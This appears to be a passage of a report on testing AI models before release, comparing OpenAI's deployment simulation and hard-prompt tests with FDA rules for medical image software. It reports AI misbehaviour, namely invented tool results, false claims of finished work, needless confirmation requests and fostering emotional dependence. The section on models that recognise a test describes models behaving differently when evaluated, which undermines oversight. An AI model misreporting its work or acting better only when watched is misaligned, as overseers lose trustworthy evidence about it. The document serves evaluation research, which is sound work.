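Missing a third of heart attacks rather than a thirteenth is a large difference in practice, but the two rows describe different programs tested on different patients. Sensitivity also varied with the type of heart attack. The pooled figure was 94.4% for attacks that raise a particular segment of the tracing and 65.0% for those that do not, which are harder to see. If the prospective studies included more of the harder type, that alone would lower their sensitivity. On the pooled figures, this could explain the whole gap only if the harder type made up about 96% of the heart attacks in the prospective studies and 7% in the retrospective ones. So the mix of patients may explain a good part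 of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Gaelzer and colleagues also judged half of the ten studies to be at high risk of bias, largely because of how those studies selected patients. A cleaner comparison would be to run the same program on old records and then on new patients at the same hospitals. OpenAI has done something similar with its chatbots.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

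OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, using only those of users whose settings allow it, and remove identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
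4. They fix the list of categories and the grader's instructions, then grade the replies. The share that the grader flags in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The test of the method covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary ChatGPT use.

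Williams and colleagues made blind forecasts only for GPT-5.4. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after those models were in use. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, later improved the method, and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the forecast rate with the real rate and expresses the error as the ratio of the larger to the smaller. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 in 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. That was the typical error, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so their agreement is evidence about the simulation's accuracy but not the grader's.

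### Forecasts from hard cases

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations in which OpenAI's earlier models misbehaved. The FDA advises makers of medical devices against choosing test cases by their own device's performance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts are not real-world rates, but a developer might still hope that they show whether a new model will do worse in use than its predecessor.

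The comparison covered nine categories of forbidden content, such as hate and graphic violence, over three releases, for a total of 27 changes. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Size of the real change | Changes | Simulation right about direction | Challenging Prompts right about direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

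The hard prompts predicted the direction of large changes little better than chance. Three of their six misses were in extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change at any release, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. The hard prompts also gave the wrong direction twice for help with violent crime. For example, the share of unsafe replies to them rose from 2.1% with GPT-5.2 to 2.9% with GPT-5.4, while the real rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies.

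The comparison covers only 13 changes. The methods disagreed on five, and the simulation was right each time. That would happen about 3% of the time if the methods were equally good, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because three of the five disagreements came from the extremism prompts failing in the same way. Only four of the 13 changes came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation was right on all four and the hard prompts on two.

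Neither method was much better than guessing for the smaller changes. This matters less for safety, but a small rise on either test is not enough to conclude that the model has got worse.

### Forecasts from assuming that nothing changes

A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4 across all 20 categories. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that occurred. The simulation's average score was slightly worse than the simpler method's (p = 0.66), though it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories.

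The table shows six of the categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast wrong by a factor of | "No change" wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
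| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that misstated tool results would triple, which no one could have learned from the old model's rate. It also predicted that the calculator trick would become about six times rarer, but the trick became three times more common. OpenAI could have concluded from the forecast that it had nearly solved the problem. Without the calculator trick, the two methods would have scored about the same.

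Williams and colleagues note that the simulation did better than the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is a fair description of the simulation's strength, but it is partly built into the comparison, because the "no change" forecast must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in any category that changed that much. A developer also does not know before release which categories will change. A large predicted change is therefore worth investigating, but a prediction of no change is only mildly reassuring.

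They also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results, and both corrections made their method look worse. One mistake was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Before the corrections, the simulation's advantage over the hard prompts in forecasting exact rates looked very strong (p = 0.006). Afterwards it was marginal (p = 0.047), and they say it should not count as a confirmed prediction.

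### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the real ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by repeating the simulation after release on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Any difference between the simulated and real GPT-5.4 rates must then come from the simulation or chance.

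Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that a perfect simulation of ChatGPT would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the software that serves users, a problem they have since fixed. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that the typical error from this source is only a factor of 1.2. But the software had changed so much that the company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so step 5 has not yet given a clean result for that model.

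The changing mix of conversations is a smaller but permanent problem. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, so even a perfect simulation of last month's traffic would predict next month's rates somewhat inaccurately.

AI agents are harder to replay. The result of an agent's action depends on files and websites that may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool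 responses, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, though a stronger model might still find differences.

### Public conversations as a stand-in

Outside evaluators cannot replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether a public collection could take their place. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with users who agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

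For 95% of the forecasts, the real rate was within a factor of 11. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Because the rates in the study varied by a factor of about 10,000, this is precise enough to separate a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a model's failure rate has doubled. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

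It did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including false claims of finished work and invented tool results. They report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. That figure probably reflects a few extreme cases or a different way of measuring, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 times across eight categories that include these six. The weakness is still serious, because these six categories account for about three quarters of the failures the grader flagged in the GPT-5.4 traffic.

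This is partly because two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People in 2023 also rarely asked a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 flagged a problem in their replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This is the best evidence here that tests on provoked failures can predict something about ordinary use. But Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as a readiness to go along with bad requests. Both scores also followed a similar trend over time, so the methods may agree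 partly because newer models are better at most things.

### Why developers keep their hard cases

OpenAI still uses Challenging Prompts and describes the simulation as an addition to them. Its main argument is that some rare failures are too severe to miss. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Missing it hardly matters if it is a rude reply, but even one working plan for a biological weapon may be too many. The only way to find out whether a model would produce such a plan is to ask for it in as many ways as a determined attacker might. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many requests. A search like this looks for the worst case and does not estimate a rate.

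Old conversations also cannot include requests that only a new model could fulfil. If a new model can run a laboratory robot, nobody will have asked the old model to misuse the robot. Some of the rare-event methods described earlier could help a simulation find rarer failures, but they also depend on the conversations in the sample.

Testing on hard cases also requires fewer graded replies. If a new model doubled the rate of some failure from 0.05% to 0.1% of replies, an evaluator would need about 47,000 graded replies from each of the old and new models to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the same change doubled the failure rate on a hard set from 10% to 20%, about 200 replies from each would be enough. But the smaller test can replace the larger one only if the failure rate on the hard set moves with the rate in use, and in OpenAI's data it often did not. Hard cases are better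 suited to checking whether a developer has fixed a known fault, because the evaluator then wants to measure failures on the hard set itself.

The hard tests and the simulation can also measure different systems. OpenAI runs its hard prompts on the model without the filters that protect users, so a failure in these tests may never reach a user.

| Test cases | What the results can support | What they cannot support |
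|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | The detector can tell the extremes apart, and one that fails even here is not worth using | Error rates on doubtful cases |
| Prompts on which earlier models failed | A known fault remains or has gone, or a severe failure is possible | The rate in use, or whether it will rise or fall |
| Recent conversations replayed with the new model | Approximate rates of failures more common than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and the direction of large changes | Rarer failures, and misuse of abilities that the old model lacked |
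| Old public conversations | Very rough rates of failures in ordinary chat | Rates for agents, or small differences between models |
| New patients, or real traffic after release | The rate in use, as far as the reference standard or grader is correct | A decision made before release |

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a tumour looks the same whether or not a hospital is running a study. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or a test.

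| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Written reasoning mentions being tested for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| Four tests of coding, mathematics and question answering | 98.9% to 100% | 0% |

The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The last column suggests that a model can recognise a test without acting on it. In the coding and mathematics tests, the model could identify nearly every transcript as a test but never mentioned being tested for alignment while it worked. In one of the scheming tests, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, it mentioned this 44% of the time. OpenAI states that such awareness has already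 influenced the results of behavioural tests.

Systems normally fail more often on hard cases than in use, so a developer can treat a low failure rate on hard cases as a good sign. But if a model behaves better because it has noticed the test, its failure rate on hard cases could be lower than its rate in use, and no reweighting would correct the difference. Challenging Prompts should be less affected because they come from real conversations. Their poor forecasts are therefore more likely to result from how OpenAI selected them than from the model noticing the test, although Williams and colleagues did not measure test awareness on those prompts.

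The problem has become more pressing with newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The outside evaluator Apollo Research, quoted by the AI news outlet Transformer, said the model noticed it was being tested so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra could not tell the simulated tasks from real ones, that result is better evidence about its everyday coding than a low rate of misbehaviour on a test it recognised. But everyday coding gives a model few chances to do something catastrophic, so developers still depend on invented tests for those situations, and these are the easiest kind for a model to recognise.

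## Which validation rules for medical image classifiers carry over to other AI systems?

The rules for choosing, labelling and protecting test cases work for language models with little change. Other rules are harder to apply because they assume a fixed product, a definable group of patients and a physical fact such as a biopsy result. Most of the rules in this section come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In August 2026, it published ideas for adapting them to generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers.

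### What the FDA requires and what it recommends

On 28 September 2022, the FDA issued two guidance documents on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, such as polyps on a colon scan. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers studies of clinicians using the software, and a companion document covers tests of the software by itself. Companies may follow the recommendations in these documents or take another approach that satisfies the law.

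The FDA regulation 21 CFR 892.2070 covers software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. A company must describe the test methods and data that it fixed in advance, and must show that the software improves clinicians' performance. Its test set must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with a second disease, to estimate performance in each group with a confidence interval. Software for colon and lung CT scans comes under a different regulation, and the FDA only recommends that companies report its results by group.

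| Rule for image software | Status | Equivalent for a language model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the test methods and data in advance | Required under 892.2070 | Fix the failure categories, grader and thresholds before running the model | Well |
| Report important groups with intervals | Required under 892.2070 | Report each failure category and language with intervals | Well, but there are many more groups |
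| Show that clinicians do better with the software | Required under 892.2070 | Compare people working with and without the model | Well, for models that assist people |
| Add rare and hard cases, but don't choose them by the software's own results | Recommended | Choose hard requests without looking at the model's errors | Well, if known failures go in a separate set |
| Limit the reuse of test cases | Recommended | Keep prompts away from the developers and replace them regularly | Well, but it conflicts with constant retesting |
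| Keep the experts who set the right answers out of the reader study | Recommended | Use graders who are independent of the developer | Partly, because graders share errors |
| Sample the patients the software is meant for | Recommended | Sample real conversations | Partly, because the mix keeps changing |
| Explain how each case's true status was established | Recommended | Check a log where one exists, and otherwise use a panel | Partly, because most failures have no equivalent of a biopsy |

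### Hard cases and the software's own errors

The FDA permits enriched test sets because, when a disease is rare, a study of patients as they arrive may need far too many people. It also encourages stress tests, which add cases that are unusually hard for clinicians. These cases must still come from the patients the software is meant for. For example, a company testing general polyp software could add small polyps.

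The FDA warns that precision calculated from an enriched set needs correcting with a prevalence estimate from outside the study, and that clinicians who notice an unusual number of sick patients may read images differently. In the companion guidance, the FDA suggests that a good study might report results for both an enriched set and a set of consecutive patients from each hospital. Language-model developers can do the same, and OpenAI does roughly this by running both its Challenging Prompts and its simulation of ordinary traffic.

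Challenging Prompts also break the FDA's recommendation not to choose cases by how the software performed on them. Suppose an old detector and its replacement each miss 100 of 1,000 real failures, and their misses are unrelated. If a company builds a test set from the 100 cases the old detector missed, the new one will catch about 90 of them. Sensitivity will seem to have risen from 0% to 90%, although the two detectors are equally sensitive. The new detector's other 90 or so misses are among the 900 cases the company left out.

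In practice, successive models from one company share many errors, so the illusion would be smaller. It may still help explain why these prompts predict real changes so poorly, and it is a reason to keep known failures separate from the stress test. Testers can choose stress-test cases by features they can define without running the model, such as very long conversations or requests that mix two languages.

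### Reusing test cases

Repeatedly testing on the same cases makes software look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 100 failures, and each version truly catches 90%. By chance, the best version will catch about 95 of them. If the developer picks that version and reports its score, the reported miss rate will be about 5%, half the true rate. This can happen even if nobody trained on the test cases or meant to cheat.

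For this reason the FDA encourages new test cases whenever a company has trained the software since its last test. If a company wants to reuse cases anyway, the FDA recommends these controls:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger pool that grows over time, and retire cases from outdated equipment.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times each case can be used.
- Keep a "firewall", so that the people who develop the software see only summary results and never the cases.
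- Log every use of the data, with who used it, the test conditions and the summary results.
- Use new clinicians in each new reader study.

The company should also report results separately for reused and fresh cases. In the example, the chosen version would score about 95% on reused failures and about 90% on fresh ones. The FDA acknowledges that the intervals for these smaller groups will be wide, but the direction of the difference is informative.

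All of this applies to language models, but an outside evaluator who tests a commercial chatbot usually has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, so a firewall around the test set also depends on the developer not keeping or studying them. The log of test-set use is the easiest control to copy. The FDA wants it to include tests whose results the company never reported to the agency. A chatbot developer could likewise list every version it ran on a test set, including those it didn't publish. Readers could then judge how much of a good score might come from picking the best of many attempts.

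A strict firewall also keeps developers from finding out what went wrong, because they see only summary results. They need a second set of cases that they can study freely, and the known failures are a good choice for it.

### Results by group and claims about groups

The FDA asks for an estimate and an interval for each important group. It asks for enough cases to support a claim statistically only when a company makes a specific claim about a group. A company that makes several claims must also adjust for their number, using a method chosen in advance.

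This distinction would help a chatbot developer with 20 failure categories. To claim that the failure rate in one category is below 1%, the developer needs 299 cases with no failures. Making that claim for all 20 categories raises the risk that at least one claim is false. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% risk of error by 20, which raises the number needed to 597 cases per category, or about 12,000 in total. A developer who made the claim for only the three most dangerous categories would need 408 cases for each, or about 1,200 in total, and could publish the failure rates for the other 17 as estimates only.

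Under this rule, a company that makes no claim about a group can test very few people from it. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) partly closes this loophole by recommending a reasonable number of patients from every group, even when the company makes no claim about it. The draft extends the approach of the imaging guidance to AI in medical devices generally. It warns that good results in some groups can mask poor results in others, a problem also called hidden stratification. The groups should usually include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, and sometimes the skill of the user.

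The draft also recommends that test data come from different hospitals than the training data, and suggests that at least three hospitals or health systems in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be conversations from several products and countries. The draft's appendices include an example model card (a short standard description of a model, its tests and its limits) and an example public summary that contains one.

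The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and had not finished it by October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

### Two kinds of false positive and unclear results

In the companion guidance, the FDA recommends reporting false positives separately for healthy and sick patients. Suppose software for finding lung nodules makes an average of 0.5 false marks per scan in healthy patients and 1.5 in patients with nodules, perhaps because diseased lungs have more odd shapes. The overall average is 1.0 in a test set where half the patients have nodules, but about 0.52 where only 1 in 50 does. A reader who has both rates can calculate the average for any hospital from its share of patients with nodules. A chatbot developer could similarly report wrongful refusals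 separately for everyday conversations and for conversations on sensitive subjects.

In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks companies to explain how they handled cases in which the reference standard was unclear or missing. STARD-AI, also published in 2025, covers similar ground for researchers. It is a checklist of what a study of an AI diagnostic test should report, and it builds on the earlier STARD 2015, which the FDA cites. Under STARD-AI, authors report whether they enrolled patients consecutively, at random or by convenience, how severe the disease was in those who had it, and how they handled unclear results from either the test or the reference standard. They also separate the group analyses they planned from those they thought of later.

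PROBAST+AI helps reviewers of prediction model studies judge the risk of bias in the choice of participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A study that openly reports a badly chosen sample can therefore satisfy STARD-AI, but a reviewer using PROBAST+AI would still mark it down.

The way evaluators count unclear results can greatly change a chatbot's measured failure rate. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 80, fully helps with 5 and gives vague or partial help with 15. The failure rate is 5% if partial help counts as safe, 20% if it counts as a failure, and 5.9% if the evaluator drops the unclear cases. An evaluator who chooses among these rules after seeing the results can change the reported rate fourfold. Evaluators should therefore decide how to count partial help in advance and publish the number of such replies.

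### Testing people together with the software

The FDA cares most about whether clinicians do better with the software than without it. In the usual study, a group of clinicians reads the same images both ways. If they do so in separate sessions, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between them so that the clinicians forget the images.

Some software is meant as a second check, so a clinician reads each image alone and then immediately rereads it with the software's marks. Clinicians who know that help is coming may be careless on the first reading, which makes the software look more useful than it is. The FDA suggests picking some images at random to be read only once, and telling the clinician which ones only after the first reading.

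The same design suits language models that assist people, and the 2026 study of beginners in biology used a version of it. A company could also use it to test whether a detector helps the moderators who review its alarms. The invented detector has a precision of 4%, so moderators might soon start dismissing its alarms without reading them. The company could then infer little from the detector's 92.7% sensitivity about how many failures the moderators stop.

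### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether its ideas fit within the agency's existing legal powers.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes how the FDA would rate a product's risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the product acts, from giving general information to treating patients without supervision. The second measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department would rate high on the second scale even though it is only advice, and adding "talk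 to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

The FDA proposes what it calls a competency-based approach to testing. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning rather than every situation that could arise, and the doctor then works under supervision. The agency would do something similar with AI products, in two stages before release.

The first stage is a large set of automated tests in ten areas. Three concern safety, such as recognising emergencies and staying within the product's purpose. Four concern clinical skill, including drug doses and clear communication. Two concern reliability across repeated runs, rewordings and groups of patients, and one concerns products that carry out tasks on their own. Reviewers would count errors in both directions, so a product would fail if it sent every user to an emergency department or refused too many legitimate questions. Companies would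 still have to set their methods in advance, including the scope, scoring, expert judges and pass marks, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

The second stage uses real or realistic patients. A company could run the product on old patient records, or alongside normal care with its answers hidden from doctors. It could also use trained actors as patients, have clinicians judge the product's answers on real cases, or run a study that enrolls new patients. Riskier products would need the more demanding methods.

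This approach is reasonable because, according to MedTech Dive, the FDA acknowledges that generative products may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. But comparing a product to a doctor assumes that passing a well-chosen exam means it can also handle related cases that were not on the exam, which is much less certain for AI than for people. An exam would reveal a weakness like the Adelaide network's with cervical hip fractures only if it included the right subclasses, so the competency approach depends as much on a good list of categories as the older rules do.

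Existing medical exams are also poor tests for AI, because models may have trained on public question sets. The FDA acknowledges this problem, according to Innolitics. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes one such set, MedQA, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam.

### No fixed population and no biopsy

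The makers of polyp software can say which patients it is for and sample them, but a general chatbot has no defined group of users to sample. People ask it about anything, and a conversation that begins with general information can turn into instructions about what to do. The FDA thinks features such as open-ended inputs make it harder to confine a product to its intended use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*.

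A company can avoid much of the difficulty by restricting the product. UpDoc, a medical product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. The older rules can work for a product like that. For a general chatbot, the closest thing to a sample of patients is a random sample of recent conversations. Only the developer has that sample, and it goes out of date within weeks.

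Some users also change their behaviour to defeat the system, a problem that tumours don't pose for image classifiers. If each new wording of a dangerous request has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The share of attempts that succeed is therefore a misleading measure of safety against determined attackers. A report is more informative if it gives the effort a successful attack took, such as the number of attempts or hours, and the attackers' access and skill.

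The lack of a definitive test such as a biopsy is a bigger problem for evaluating text than for evaluating image classifications. In 2026, the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not approval, to two products that draft chest X-ray reports, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A detector for collapsed lungs can only miss a collapsed lung or report one that isn't there. A draft report can also put a finding on the wrong side, get its severity wrong, or omit a finding that evaluators didn't think to list. Evaluators can still measure sensitivity for each listed finding, using a scan or a panel of radiologists as the reference standard. A person or a model has to judge the rest of the text, and the AI models that Fox and colleagues tested as graders of medical notes did little better than chance at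 noticing missing facts.

Where there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a typical clinician. Suppose 20 clinicians answer the same question, and 12 give the answer that the panel prefers. An AI product that agrees with one of the other eight is wrong by the first standard but may do as well as a typical clinician by the second. A company should therefore state which standard it will use before it sees any results.

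The rules on experts carry over well. The FDA recommends that the clinicians who decide the right answers not also be readers in the study, and that companies describe these clinicians' qualifications, the instructions they received and how they settled disagreements. In the companion guidance, the FDA mentions drawing many random panels from the same group of experts and recalculating the results for each, so that the margin of error includes the experts' disagreements. An evaluator who has several people rate a chatbot's replies could do the same.

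Innolitics reports that the FDA would also accept a language model as a judge if it were independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. By that standard, an OpenAI model would not qualify to judge another OpenAI model. But graders from different companies also share many errors, so people still need to check a sample.

### Updates and recognised tests

Image software usually stays the same between releases, and the FDA may require new tests after a change to its training data or settings. A product built on a language model can also change when someone edits its instructions, its filters or the documents it searches, or when the model's supplier updates the model. The FDA holds that a company must test the final product as people will use it, not just the model inside it. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA also asks companies to explain any difference between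 the version they tested and the version they released.

AI developers would do well to adopt both ideas, as OpenAI's trouble with mismatched software in its GPT-5.4 forecasts suggests.

Frequent updates call for frequent tests, which conflicts with the limit on reusing cases. Innolitics' founder has proposed rerunning a test every night to catch changes that a supplier makes without notice. If a company ran 500 cases each night and used no case more than five times, it would need 36,500 cases a year. That many cases of a rare failure will never exist. But the limit exists to stop developers from tuning the software to the test, so a company could keep a fixed set of cases for nightly checks if the developers learned only whether the score had moved. It would need fresh cases to measure how good a new version was.

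The FDA's guidance on image software also warns that clinicians may read images differently in a study because they know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. A similar problem can arise with a language model, which may itself notice that it is being tested. Running the product alongside normal care with its answers hidden helps, because the cases are real and give the model few signs of a test.

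That method works well for a single output, such as a draft X-ray report. It works poorly for conversations, because the patient never sees the product's reply and cannot respond to it. A company could still test each reply separately, as OpenAI does in its simulation, but this would miss failures that build up over several turns.

### Objections to the proposal

RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, says the FDA had received more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating products by independence and potential harm, but asks the agency to refine the scheme. It warns that a badly calibrated rating scheme could delay useful products or discourage investment.

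According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has not explained how much evidence each level of risk would require, how the levels would fit its three existing classes of medical device, or which generative products count as devices at all. According to another legal article, Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. These gaps matter especially for rare failures. The FDA itself asks how many cases the second stage of testing should include, and without a number, a company could pass after testing very few cases in the most dangerous categories.

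The most important disagreement is over what must happen before release. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product beforehand in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports the trade, arguing that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since its clients would pay less before their products earned money, but its argument about unpredicted failures is sound. The FDA itself has said that static tests are not designed to predict behaviour in real use, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*.

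For rare and severe failures, monitoring after release is a poor substitute for testing before it. Suppose a product gives a million answers a month, one in 10,000 of them is dangerous, and clinicians review a random 1,000 answers each month. The reviewers have about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous answer each month, and on average about 1,000 dangerous answers would reach patients before the reviewers saw one. Complaints and injuries might reveal the problem sooner, but only after people were hurt. An enriched test with a few hundred emergencies could have found the same failure before release, provided that someone had thought to include that kind of emergency.

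Systems also have to be monitored after release. One group commenting on an earlier FDA draft objected that the agency encouraged this monitoring without requiring it, and did not clearly set out mechanisms such as regular reports or outside audits, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*. In its new paper, the FDA asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

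Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is on the FDA's list of priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. It could still take a long time to become final. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that the key guidance documents followed only years later.
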